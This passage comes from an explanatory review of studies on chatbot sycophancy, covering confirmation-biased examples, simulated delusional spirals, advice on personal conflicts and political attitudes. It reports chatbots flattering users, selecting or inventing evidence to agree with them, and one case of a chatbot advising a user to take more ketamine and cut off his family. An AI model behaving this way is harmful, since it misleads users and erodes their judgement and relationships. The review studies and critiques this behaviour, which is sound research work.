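Random examples led to five times as many discoveries as the default assistant, a difference of 23.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 34.0). Confirming examples did not do reliably worse than disconfirming ones, although Batista and Griffiths had predicted they would. The 5.7-point gap could easily be due to chance (p = .143). The default assistant did significantly worse than the disconfirming adviser only on a one-sided test (p = .043), and the two-sided 95% interval for that difference just includes zero.

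So the best adviser was the one that ignored the user's guess, and an adviser that always supplied a counterexample was much less useful. Klayman and Ha's distinction between two ways of seeking disconfirmation suggests why. You can look at any case outside your guess, or at the cases most likely to expose your error. Someone who guesses "going up by two" might receive 2-8-14 from the disconfirming adviser. That triple refutes the guess, but it still fits "evenly spaced" and "increasing even numbers", and the participant has only one more triple to see. A random triple such as 30-4-18 rules out all three rules at once. The experiment did not test this explanation, but it fits the results. An adviser that opposes every guess still chooses its examples based on the guess, as an agreeing one does.

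Praise did not seem to have much effect on whether participants discovered the rule. They discovered it somewhat more often with the agreeable AI, which was instructed to make them feel intelligent and correct, than with the default assistant. In this game, any harm came from the choice of examples rather than the AI's tone.

Confidence changed far more than discovery did. It rose by 9.5 points from the first guess to the last with confirming examples and by 5.4 with the default assistant. It fell by 20.6 points with disconfirming examples and by 56.8 with random ones. The difference in confidence change between confirming and disconfirming examples was clear (p < .001), and it remained when Batista and Griffiths looked only at people who never found the rule.

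These changes also give a rough idea of how well confidence matched accuracy. Ratings can't go below zero, so a group whose confidence fell by 56.8 points must have started at an average of at least 56.8. If the default group started at about the same level, as random assignment makes likely, it finished above 60, even though only about 6% of its members were right.

### How far the result can be trusted

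The game is short, artificial and unimportant to the players. Participants saw only two new triples and couldn't test their own ideas or get information elsewhere. Most real advice isn't like this, and a chatbot that leans towards the user's view can also supply facts the user lacked. In the economic decisions Conlon and Schwardmann studied, the default chatbot's arguments leaned towards the user's view, yet on average it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together.

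Participants also dropped out at different rates. The final confidence rating was missing for 16.1% of the random group but only 1.8% of the confirming group. People who felt lost may have been more likely to leave, which would make random examples look better than they were. This bias is probably too small to explain the main result. If 16.1% of the random group's final guesses were also missing, and none of those people would have found the rule, the discovery rate would fall from 29.5% to about 25%, still four times the default assistant's rate.

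The scoring is a bigger limitation. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the answers, and counted one as correct only if it gave "even numbers" as the sole requirement. A participant who moved from "going up by two" to "increasing even numbers" had learned something, but scored the same as one who learned nothing. This may hide progress, particularly in the disconfirming group, where each new triple ruled out one mistaken idea. "Any three numbers" was also scored as wrong, although no triple of even numbers can refute it.

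Batista and Griffiths conclude that the default assistant behaved like the confirming adviser. The evidence for this is fairly good on confidence. On discovery, their equivalence test counted any difference smaller than 11.9 percentage points as negligible. That margin is generous for a group with a 5.9% success rate, since a group that succeeded three times as often would still fall just within it.

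The default assistant may not have been sycophantic in the ordinary sense. When someone proposes a pattern in a number game, 8-10-12 is a natural continuation of 2-4-6. Batista and Griffiths suggest that the model may treat a stated guess as a request for supporting examples, or may favour responses that keep the conversation consistent. Training on human approval is therefore only one possible cause. The effect on the participant is the same whatever the cause, but reducing flattery might not prevent it.

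The experiment also didn't cover suspicious users. The model assumes that users treat the examples as fair draws, and none of the five groups was warned that the examples might not be.

### How a rational user can spiral

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, followed a simulated user through a much longer conversation and then made that user suspicious. They wanted to explain cases like that of Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and on the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

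Their model concerns a single question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. In each round, four things happen:

1. The user states an opinion, choosing each answer as often as their current belief in it suggests.
2. The chatbot privately looks at two pieces of evidence, for instance the day's headlines. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial reply reports one at random and truthfully. A sycophantic reply reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and invents it if necessary.
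4. The user updates by Bayes' rule, taking the reply as impartial.

A number π, between 0 and 1, sets how often the chatbot gives a sycophantic reply. The user starts undecided, at 50%. Chandra and colleagues ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π and counted a "catastrophic" spiral whenever the user became at least 99% sure of the false answer.

Each report multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A user who starts at even odds therefore reaches 99 to 1 in favour of the false answer after receiving twelve more reports for it than against it. This almost never happens with an impartial chatbot. But when the chatbot is sycophantic, a user who leans slightly towards the false answer states it more often, receives more support for it and leans further.

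The rate of spiralling rose steadily with π. It was already above the impartial chatbot's at π = 0.1 and reached one half at π = 1, where the replies carry no information about the world. Users are then equally likely to become certain of either answer, depending on which opinion they happened to voice first. As in the number game, the average belief hasn't moved, but individuals are nearly certain. Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that made things up at random, regardless of the user's opinion. It caused some spirals, but fewer at every level, so the harm comes partly from replies that follow the user's opinion and not only from the falsehoods.

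Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals less common than with an inventive sycophant, but they still increased with π. A "factual" sycophant can only choose which of two true items to mention. Both items point to the truth 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. In the other 64% of cases, at least one item is misleading, and the sycophant can use it to support a mistaken user. An impartial chatbot would report a misleading item only 40% of the time.

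It is unclear how often this would happen outside a simulation. Chandra and colleagues use the SycEval study to roughly estimate π, the rate at which a chatbot selects evidence to please, at 50% to 70% for real chatbots. But SycEval's rate includes agreement with users who were right, so it may be a poor guide to π. The simulated user also hears only from the chatbot for 100 rounds, while a real user may also hear from a doctor or a sceptical relative. In *Escape from Delusional Echo Trap*, Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti (2026) built a related model in which strong, authentic outside evidence can reverse a false belief that flattery has entrenched.

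Real conversations show some sign of this feedback. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analyses chat logs in which users expressed delusions, often that the chatbot was sentient. Chatbots endorsed a delusion in 28.6% of their messages, and users did so in 15.3% of theirs. A statistical model in which the user and chatbot influenced each other fitted the logs much better than one in which the chatbot did not affect the user. Because the logs come from people who had delusions, they can't show how often ordinary conversations go this way. The better fit also does not prove that the chatbots caused the beliefs.

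### When the user knows about the sycophancy

Chandra and colleagues then gave the simulated user a correct understanding of how a sycophantic chatbot chooses its replies. This "informed" user doesn't know π, how often the chatbot is sycophantic, and starts by treating every value as equally likely. After each reply, the user revises both its belief about vaccines and its estimate of π.

Knowledge of the sycophancy made spirals much rarer at every level of π but did not eliminate them. For π between 0.1 and 0.5, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. From 0.6 upwards they declined, because the replies matched the user's opinions so closely that the user stopped trusting them. Such a user avoids the delusion but learns little and remains near 50%. A moderately sycophantic chatbot is more dangerous because its replies are often informative enough that ignoring them would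 be a mistake.

Unexpectedly, informed users spiralled more often with a factual sycophant than with one that made things up. Chandra and colleagues suggest that selected truths leave fewer statistical traces than inventions do, which makes the bias harder for users to detect. They compare this with "Bayesian persuasion" in economics, where a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate can raise the conviction rate even though the judge knows the prosecutor's strategy.

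Probability theory limits how often the informed user can go this badly wrong. To move from even odds to 99% belief in the false answer, the user must see replies that are 99 times as probable under the false answer as under the true one. By Ville's inequality, a standard result about sequences of fair bets, this happens in at most 1 in 99 conversations, averaged over all the values of π that the user considered equally likely. It can happen more often at particular values. This limit does not apply to the naive user, whose picture of the chatbot is wrong from the start. "Even in ideal Bayesians" therefore covers two very different risks, which reach 50% for the naive user and average at most about 1% for the informed user. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates still matter at scale, since 0.1% of a billion users is a million people.

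Real people may gain less from knowing that a chatbot is sycophantic. Torres came to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him, but his spiral continued. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested warnings on 2,610 people, each of whom discussed a real personal conflict with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner throughout the conversation. One version of the banner warned that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong.

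That warning lowered participants' moral trust in the chatbot by 0.18 standard deviations (a measure of how widely people's answers spread) and their rating of its objectivity by 0.11. It did not reliably change their views of the conflict. Their belief that they were in the right fell by 0.08 standard deviations (95% confidence interval from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.03), and their willingness to repair the relationship rose by 0.06 (from a fall of 0.05 to a rise of 0.17). The researchers had set 0.15 as the smallest effect worth detecting, and both intervals extend slightly past that, so the warning may still have had a small benefit.

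The warning also left participants feeling just as understood and validated as before. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may work partly through those feelings, which a warning about accuracy doesn't change. The simulated user has no such feelings, so only evidence can mislead it.

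## Personal conflicts: a single conversation and three weeks of advice

Feelings matter most in advice about quarrels with friends, partners and relatives, where a chatbot can flatter the user as well as agree with their opinions. Cheng and colleagues, whose full study appeared in *Science* in March 2026, call flattery of the user social sycophancy. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. For example, if someone writes that they think they did something wrong, the model might answer that they did what was right for them.

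The study first compares 11 models with human advisers, and then tests the effect of sycophantic advice in three experiments with 2,405 people.

### How often the models sided with the user

Cheng and colleagues gave the models 11,587 prompts. Of these, 3,027 were ordinary requests for advice, and 6,560 were statements about doing something harmful, such as putting a former supervisor's signature on a piece of work. The other 2,000 were posts from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether the writer behaved badly. The researchers used only posts where the vote went against the writer. In one example, cited by The Decoder, someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park with no bins.

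A judge model then checked whether each reply explicitly affirmed what the user had done or planned to do. The replies did so in 51% of the forum disputes and 47% of the harmful cases. The human figure for the forum posts is 0% only because the researchers selected the posts that way. Another group of readers would probably have sided with a few of the writers.

Human advisers affirmed the action in 39% of ordinary requests for advice. According to the paper's abstract, the models did so "49% more often than humans", which reports interpret differently. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes the models as 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm, which would put them at 39 × 1.49 ≈ 58%. The Decoder treats the gaps as percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.

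The paper's chart shows that percentage points are the correct unit, since according to its caption each bar's label gives the difference from the 39% human baseline. The neighbouring chart, for the forum posts, uses the same kind of label with a baseline of 0%, and a relative increase from zero is undefined. The least agreeable model was therefore 38 points above the human advisers and the most agreeable was 55 points above them. On average the models were more than twice as likely as people to affirm the user (87/39 ≈ 2.2), so the usual wording understates the gap. The average gap is 49 points in the abstract but 48 in the detailed results.

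The 87% covers only replies that explicitly affirmed or declined to affirm the action. For the median model, that was 885 of the 3,027 requests for advice. A model that affirmed the user in 87% of those 885 replies did so about 770 times, or in roughly a quarter of all its replies. Cheng and colleagues report in their October 2025 preprint that the findings held when they also counted implicit affirmation.

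### Three experiments on people

Cheng and colleagues preregistered all three experiments, filing their planned analyses before seeing the data. The participants lived in the United States and were 38 years old on average.

In the first experiment, 804 people each imagined themselves as the writer in one of four disputes adapted from the forum. The forum's readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had taken the writer's side. Participants did not know the readers' verdict. They read a single AI reply, which either endorsed the writer's actions or agreed with the readers. Then they wrote a message to the other person and rated how much they felt in the right and how willing they were to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour.

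The researchers also varied the tone of the replies, making some warm and informal and others neutral and machine-like. Tone had no reliable effect on either rating, and it didn't change the effect of the endorsement. Making a chatbot sound less warm would probably not solve the problem if it still took the user's side. Tone did affect one judgement of the AI itself. Sycophantic replies increased trust in its integrity, but the increase was smaller when the replies were warm.

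The second experiment, with 801 people, used the machine-like replies again. This time the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, though an AI had written all of them. Participants who thought a person had written the reply rated the adviser's integrity 1.09 points higher on a seven-point scale and were more willing to come back for advice. But the label made no reliable difference to how strongly participants felt they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship.

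Sycophancy had a stronger effect on people who saw the adviser as objective. This result is harder to interpret because the researchers measured that impression instead of assigning it. People may call a reply objective because they already agree with it.

In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives that resembled one of four examples. They discussed it with one of two AIs in eight rounds of live chat. One AI endorsed the user's actions about as often as commercial models did, and the other disapproved of those actions.

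The table gives the estimated difference that the sycophantic AI made in each experiment, in points on seven-point scales.

| Rating | Tone experiment | Label experiment | Live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
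| Trust in the adviser's integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to use it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

All these differences are statistically reliable. Cheng and colleagues also express them as percentages, such as a 62% rise in how strongly participants in the tone experiment felt they were in the right. Scale points are safer because a percentage depends on where the scale starts. The same rise would be about 89% if the scale ran from 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7.

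Sycophancy changed people's judgement much less in real conflicts than in imagined ones. People probably hold firmer views about a quarrel they have lived through than about one they have only read about. The researchers steered participants towards mild conflicts to avoid distressing them, so the experiment provides little evidence about serious ones.

### Flattery or criticism?

The second AI in these experiments disapproved of the user rather than staying neutral. In the imagined disputes, its disapproval matched the judgment of the forum's readers, so by that standard it was correct. In the live chats, nobody had established who was at fault, so an AI that disapproved anyway was close to an adversarial adviser.

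Either AI could therefore have caused the difference. The published figures for the live chats imply that people rated how right they were at about 5.2 out of 7 after talking to the sycophantic AI and about 4.2 after talking to the disapproving one. Cheng and colleagues suggest that uncritical affirmation may leave people worse off than no advice, but none of their groups went without advice.

They explain that they had no neutral adviser because, when they tried neutral replies, people often took them as quiet approval. Someone who asks whether they behaved badly and hears no criticism may well conclude that they didn't. A chatbot can therefore reassure a user without taking the user's side.

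Another limit is that the study mostly measured what people intended to do. It came closest to measuring behaviour in an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person. Of those who used the non-sycophantic AI, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who used the sycophantic one. This is better evidence than a rating, because participants had to write the apology themselves. But it is easier to write an apology for a researcher than to deliver one to a sister or a flatmate.

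The AI was also given only one side of each quarrel. So were the forum's readers, who still judged the writers to be in the wrong, so a one-sided story does little to excuse the models' siding with the writers in 51% of cases. The missing side matters more in the live chats, because the researchers had deliberately asked for ambiguous conflicts, in which people's views could still change, and a careful adviser would want to know how the other person saw things. In another exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their perspective. That may be how sycophancy reduces the wish to make amends, though the experiments did not test this separately.

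In July 2026, *Science* published a critical letter by Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*. Meng accepts that the experiments show a causal effect but questions the human baseline. The main objection, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026), is that popular online comments and expert answers may not represent how people respond to each other in real life, where humans are also likely to flatter.

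In their response to *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues concede that any single baseline is imperfect, because people use the same AI as an adviser, an editor, an assistant and a neutral outside opinion. They compared the models with strangers who had no stake in the quarrel because users often see AI as similarly neutral. Judgements from online crowdworkers led to the same conclusion. The researchers say it is still unclear whether the models would look more or less sycophantic compared with a user's close friends.

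Meng's objection concerns whether the models are unusually agreeable. It doesn't affect the experiments' findings about what agreement does to people, because the experiments compared two AIs and their results would stand even if most friends were just as flattering. Meng also warned that a less sycophantic AI might seem less empathetic and put users off. The experiments give some support for this, since participants rated the disapproving AI lower on quality and trust and were less inclined to use it again.

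### Adding a neutral adviser

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), including Cheng, built a neutral adviser, which the earlier experiments lacked. All their advisers used the same version of GPT-4o and the same instructions on tone and format.

The default model already leaned towards agreement, so the researchers ran each neutral reply through it again to remove any validating language. They created the challenging adviser by adding an invented exchange to the neutral prompt. In this exchange, which was hidden from the participant, the user asked the model to point out flaws and contradictions in their reasoning. A judge model and the participants' ratings confirmed that the advisers behaved as intended.

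One experiment with 1,099 people bears directly on the problem with Cheng and colleagues' comparison. After a single conversation about a conflict, people who had talked to a sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more than those who had talked to a neutral one did, and they were no worse at taking the other person's perspective.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that some of the gap in the earlier experiments came from the disapproving AI. Blame and perspective-taking are not the same as feeling in the right or wanting to apologise, and if people do take neutrality as approval, the two advisers could have reassured them equally.

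In this paper, Ibrahim and colleagues mainly study how flattery affects people's relationships with those close to them. They first asked 228 people what they would want from a conversation about a personal problem. People valued understanding, care and recognition of their strengths much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information about equally from both.

A second group of 391 people then discussed a problem with either the sycophantic or the neutral AI. The sycophantic AI scored 0.54 standard deviations higher for emotional support and 0.73 higher for recognition, which are what people mainly want from friends and family. It scored no higher for information.

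In a third experiment, 592 people named a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult, discussed the problem with one of the AIs, and predicted how a conversation with that person would go. After talking to the sycophantic AI, they expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 standard deviations). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26). If that feeling kept them from talking to the person they had named, they would lose the one adviser who might know the other side of the story. The experiment recorded only expectations, not whether the conversations took place.

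### Three weeks of advice

For the longest experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues recruited 1,364 participants to match the American population in age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned each person to the sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to a control group with no AI, which only filled in surveys at the beginning and end.

Everyone else was supposed to have 12 conversations over three weeks, with at least seven turns in each. They chose from 16 topics, each involving a possibly unwise action, such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers selected these topics because unconditional support could be harmful in such situations. The results may therefore overstate how much a flattering chatbot affects people who mostly ask it about recipes and spreadsheets.

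The following differences are between the sycophantic and neutral groups, in standard deviations.

| Outcome | Difference | Reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to ask the AI for advice, relative to friends and family | 0.19 higher | Yes |
| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 0.20 lower | Yes |
| Feeling understood by the AI, relative to people | 0.25 higher | Yes |
| Feeling understood by people | 0.08 lower | No |
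| Intellectual humility | 0.01 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | 0.06 higher | No |
| Rating oneself above people one knows | 0.11 higher | No |
| Time spent with others | 0.03 lower | No |

Three weeks of flattery did not make people noticeably more conceited, less humble or more withdrawn from others. Of the four primary outcomes that Ibrahim and colleagues named in advance, only the inclination to ask the AI changed reliably. The fall in social satisfaction, from 5.70 to 5.51 on a seven-point scale, was an exploratory result. It remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but another team should repeat it before anyone relies on it.

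The researchers' description of a shift over time is only partly right. The stronger inclination to ask the sycophantic AI appeared early in the study and persisted. Although neither AI remembered earlier conversations, participants felt increasingly understood by both over the three weeks, and this feeling grew faster with the sycophantic one.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tried to explain why people turned to the sycophantic AI. In separate analyses, feeling understood accounted for 59% of the effect, finding the conversations helpful for 48% and being in a better mood for 34%. These add up to more than 100%, so the explanations must overlap. Greater certainty did not explain the effect. Participants were not randomly assigned to have these reactions, and people already inclined to use the AI may have judged it more generously.

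People in the neutral group felt more understood by other people than by the AI, by 0.56 points. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the difference in social satisfaction between the groups. On this account, friends and family seem less satisfying because the chatbot has become nearly as good at making someone feel understood. The same caution applies here, since a person having a bad month with their friends might report both a narrower gap and lower satisfaction.

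### What the challenging AI did

After nearly every conversation with the challenging AI, people felt less understood, were in a worse mood, found the conversation less helpful, and were less inclined to follow the advice than after conversations with the sycophantic AI. The neutral AI also did worse than the sycophantic one on these four measures.

Of these results, participants' willingness to follow the advice matters most for decisions. Ibrahim and colleagues analysed the three AIs' recommendations and found that the sycophantic AI's advice was more self-focused and less considerate of other people. So participants were most willing to act on the advice that took least account of anyone else. As in the earlier experiments, the study measured intentions rather than actions. The most considerate advice also isn't always the best, since someone who keeps giving way to a demanding relative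 may need advice to put their own needs first.

People were also less certain of their views after talking to the challenging AI than after talking to the sycophantic one. The sycophantic and neutral groups did not reliably differ, which suggests that much of the gap came from the challenge rather than from flattery. In the experiment with 391 people, however, the sycophantic AI scored 0.39 standard deviations higher than the neutral one for giving people confidence and clarity about what to do next.

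It is unknown whether the doubt helped participants, because their problems had no correct answers and the researchers did not track what happened to the friendships and habits discussed. The doubt does not seem to have done much harm, since the three AIs had similar effects on emotional well-being and dropout rates did not reliably differ. But participants received a bonus for finishing all 12 conversations, and a user at home has no such reason to return to a chatbot that keeps finding fault.

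The main results for advice-seeking and social satisfaction compare the sycophantic AI with the neutral one, so they don't show whether using any of these chatbots for three weeks is better than not using one.

### Which adviser people prefer

Ibrahim and colleagues asked a further 500 participants to have short conversations about a personal problem with all three AIs, named Model A, B and C, and pick the one they would most like to continue with. Of these participants, 54.6% chose the sycophantic AI, compared with the third expected if they had chosen at random.

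People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say that it had understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to call its advice objective. Participants chose after only three turns with each AI, which is enough to notice warmth but perhaps not to find out whether the advice works. Preferences may also depend on the kind of decision, since Conlon and Schwardmann found a contrary result about the demand for sycophancy in economic choices.

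Hall and Hart (2026) examined a similar preference in a study published in *Computers in Human Behavior*. Their 438 participants each chose a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated their thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour. Lee (2026) describes the results in a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees").

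People liked the validating chatbot more, enjoyed the conversation more and were more eager to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart take as a sign of greater mental effort.

As Lee points out, none of this measures whether anyone made a better decision. People can feel that they have learned something when they haven't. The longer replies are more objective evidence, but users may have written more simply because the chatbot raised objections for them to answer, and a long reply can still defend a bad idea.

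The default chatbot had much the same effect as the validating one on liking, enjoyment and mental effort. Hall and Hart suggest that chatbots may behave this way because people like validation. Their experiment shows that people have this preference, but only evidence about training could show that it shaped the model.

The similarity between the two chatbots is also only approximate. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 146 people. With groups that size, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about a third of a standard deviation, so it would often miss differences as small as those in the three-week study.

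## Political opinions: validating, disagreeing and partisan chatbots

A preference for validation may matter in politics too, because someone who hears only agreement about gun control or abortion could become more extreme and more certain. Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, tested this in three experiments with 3,285 people. They compared agreeing and disagreeing chatbots with each other and with a control group, which helps to show which of the two changed people's opinions.

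### A conversation about guns or about pets

In the first experiment, which had four conditions, 1,083 people in the United States each had a short conversation with GPT-4o (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*).

| Condition | What the chatbot did |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | Validated and affirmed the participant's view of gun control |
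| Disagreeable | Questioned that view and tried to open the participant to others |
| Unprompted | Discussed gun control with no added instruction |
| Control | Talked about owning dogs and cats |

Before and after the conversation, participants rated how far they agreed with gun control and how certain they were.

Iyer reports that the sycophantic chatbot raised the extremity of people's attitudes by 2.68 percentage points and their certainty by 4.04. The disagreeable chatbot lowered extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and also lowered certainty. Flattery therefore seems to account for only a little over half of the five-point gap in extremity between the two chatbots, and disagreement for the rest.

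Extremity usually means the distance between a person's answer and the middle of the scale, so when it rises, supporters and opponents of gun control move apart. If each side moves 2.68 points away from the middle, the gap between them grows by about 5.4 points. But in economic choices, Conlon and Schwardmann found that a chatbot leaning towards the user narrowed the gap.

The control group chatted about pets and spent no time thinking about gun control, so some of the difference from that group may come from thinking the issue over. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the sycophantic and disagreeable chatbots both discussed gun control, yet opinions moved in opposite directions.

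Rathje and colleagues had expected the unprompted chatbot to make attitudes more extreme too, but it had no significant effect. In the number-rule game, though, the default assistant behaved much like the confirming adviser. The difference may be because developers take more care to make their models even-handed about gun control than about number patterns. With about 270 people in each group, the political experiment could have missed a small effect, so it doesn't prove that the default chatbot was harmless.

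The second experiment had 1,019 participants, used GPT-5 as the chatbot, and covered the new topics of abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. In all three experiments, sycophantic chatbots increased the extremity and certainty of participants' views, and disagreeable ones reduced them.

There is no correct amount of support for gun control, so the study can't show whether anyone's opinion improved. For the same reason, participants' ratings of themselves are better evidence of the "overconfidence" in the paper's title than their political opinions are. After talking to a sycophantic chatbot, people were more inclined to rate themselves as better than average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, which a short conversation about immigration is unlikely to have improved. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, flattering advice on personal problems had no reliable effect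 of this kind compared with neutral advice, so the effect may be brief or may depend on the subject.

People enjoyed the sycophantic chatbots more and consistently chose them over the disagreeable ones. They also saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. People's opinions shifted by similar amounts in either direction, so validation and disagreement differed mainly in how they affected people's views of the chatbot.

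### One-sided facts or validation

A sycophantic chatbot usually tells people that they are right and also gives them facts that support their view. Rathje and colleagues tried to separate the two in their third experiment, which involved 1,183 people and three models (GPT-5, Claude and Gemini). They dropped the unprompted condition and split each of the other chatbots into a version that gave facts and a version that only validated or disagreed.

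When the chatbots gave facts, people's attitudes were more extreme after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than after talking to the disagreeable one, but there was no significant difference when they gave none. Rathje and colleagues conclude that one-sided facts make people more extreme and certain, while validation makes the conversation enjoyable. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* similarly found that the choice of examples mattered more than praise.

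The design does not fully support this conclusion. The sycophantic chatbot that gave facts also took the user's side, and no chatbot gave the same one-sided facts without doing so. The experiment therefore suggests that validation alone has little effect on extremity, but it does not show that facts would have the same effect without validation. Finding a significant difference in one pair of groups but not in the other is also weak evidence that the two pairs differ. The direct test is whether adding facts widens the gap between agreement and disagreement by more than chance would explain.

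If Rathje and colleagues are right, a developer who wants to make users less extreme has to change which facts the chatbot mentions, not just remove the compliments.

### When disagreement leaves opinions unchanged

Disagreement doesn't always moderate political views. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026), 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans each chose an issue that mattered to them and wrote down their position. They then had up to four exchanges with a GPT-4.1 chatbot, which presented itself as a member of their own party or the other one and either agreed or disagreed with them.

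Kim and colleagues measured each participant's position on a scale from 0 to 100 and calculated how far it had moved towards or away from the midpoint of 50. A move from 80 to 85, or from 20 to 15, counted as five points more extreme. They found no difference in this measure between the four chatbots. Disagreement made people's views neither more moderate nor more extreme, whichever party the chatbot claimed to belong to.

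This conflicts with the result of Rathje and colleagues. Kim and colleagues had about 500 people in each group, so they would probably have detected a five-point gap between agreement and disagreement. The results may differ because people hold firmer views on an issue they picked themselves, or because the chatbot spoke as a party member, which may have made its arguments seem like the usual party line. About a quarter of the participants also failed to identify the chatbot's stance, which would weaken any effect. Because everyone talked to a chatbot about their issue, the experiment can't rule out that all four chatbots moved opinions by the same amount.

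People's feelings about the parties did change. Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their warmth towards each party from 0 to 100, then subtracted the other party's score from that of the participant's own party. The table compares three of the chatbots with one from the participant's own party that agreed with them.

| Chatbot | Preference for own party (points) | Satisfaction (five-point scale) | Willingness to discuss politics again (five-point scale) |
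|---|---|---|---|
| Own party, disagrees | −3.12 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
| Other party, agrees | −5.29 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Other party, disagrees | −3.02 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Partisan feeling fell most among people who talked to an opposing-party chatbot that agreed with them. They warmed to the opposing party by 4.27 points, so a chatbot that agrees with its user doesn't always deepen political divisions. People who talked to a chatbot from their own party that disagreed with them also became less partisan, but mainly because they cooled towards their own party, which is less clearly an improvement. The −3.02 in the last row disappeared when Kim and colleagues looked only at people who had correctly identified the chatbot's stance.

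Disagreement reduced satisfaction by 0.7 to 0.8 points whichever party it came from, while agreement from the other party reduced it by less than 0.3. Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, and nearly all the differences had disappeared. The shifts in opinion that Rathje and colleagues found may fade too, since they also followed a single short conversation.

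Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, did find that disagreement changed minds, but in a much smaller experiment. They asked 83 students whether economic growth helps to protect the environment, and had each discuss it with a GPT-3.5 chatbot. Of those whose chatbot always opposed them, 59% changed their answer, compared with 31% of those with a balanced chatbot and 33% of those whose chatbot always agreed.

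The difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was significant. Song and colleagues list the difference between the opposing and agreeing chatbots as significant too in their summary table, but report in the main text that it wasn't. The main text is right, since 16 of 27 people changed their answer with the opposing chatbot and 9 of 27 with the agreeing one, which gives a p-value of about 0.06. They counted any change of answer, including a move to "not sure". A third of the students changed their answer after a chatbot had agreed with them, so many of these opinions can't have been very settled.

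The students trusted the opposing chatbot least, although they often credited it with stronger reasoning. Each student then discussed the same question with a research assistant who began by disagreeing with them. Students who had talked to the agreeing chatbot expressed agreement in 49% of these exchanges, compared with 31% for the opposing chatbot. In this setting, a chatbot's agreement seems to have made people more agreeable in the next conversation rather than more stubborn.

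The effect of disagreement may also depend on how extreme a person's views already are. *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025) had 336 people talk to chatbots that argued from political values. People with moderate views seemed easier to convince, while some with more extreme views became entrenched when the chatbot disagreed. This is a hypothesis for a later experiment, because it comes from a qualitative reading of the transcripts. If it is right, an average change of zero, like the one Kim and colleagues found, could occur even though some people's views softened and others' hardened.

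### Suspicion of the chatbot's politics

People regard chatbots that disagree with them as biased. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment that induced this suspicion to test whether it makes people less open to a chatbot's arguments. The 2,144 American participants each held at least one belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control is beneficial. ChatGPT then spent three rounds trying to talk them out of it, under instructions to remain truthful.

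Before the conversation, some participants saw a blank screen. Others read that ChatGPT had learned from data skewed towards the party they opposed. The strongest version of this warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.86 points with the strongest warning, a 28% smaller drop (95% confidence interval 16% to 40%). The share of people who fully reversed their view fell from 34.4% to 22.1%.

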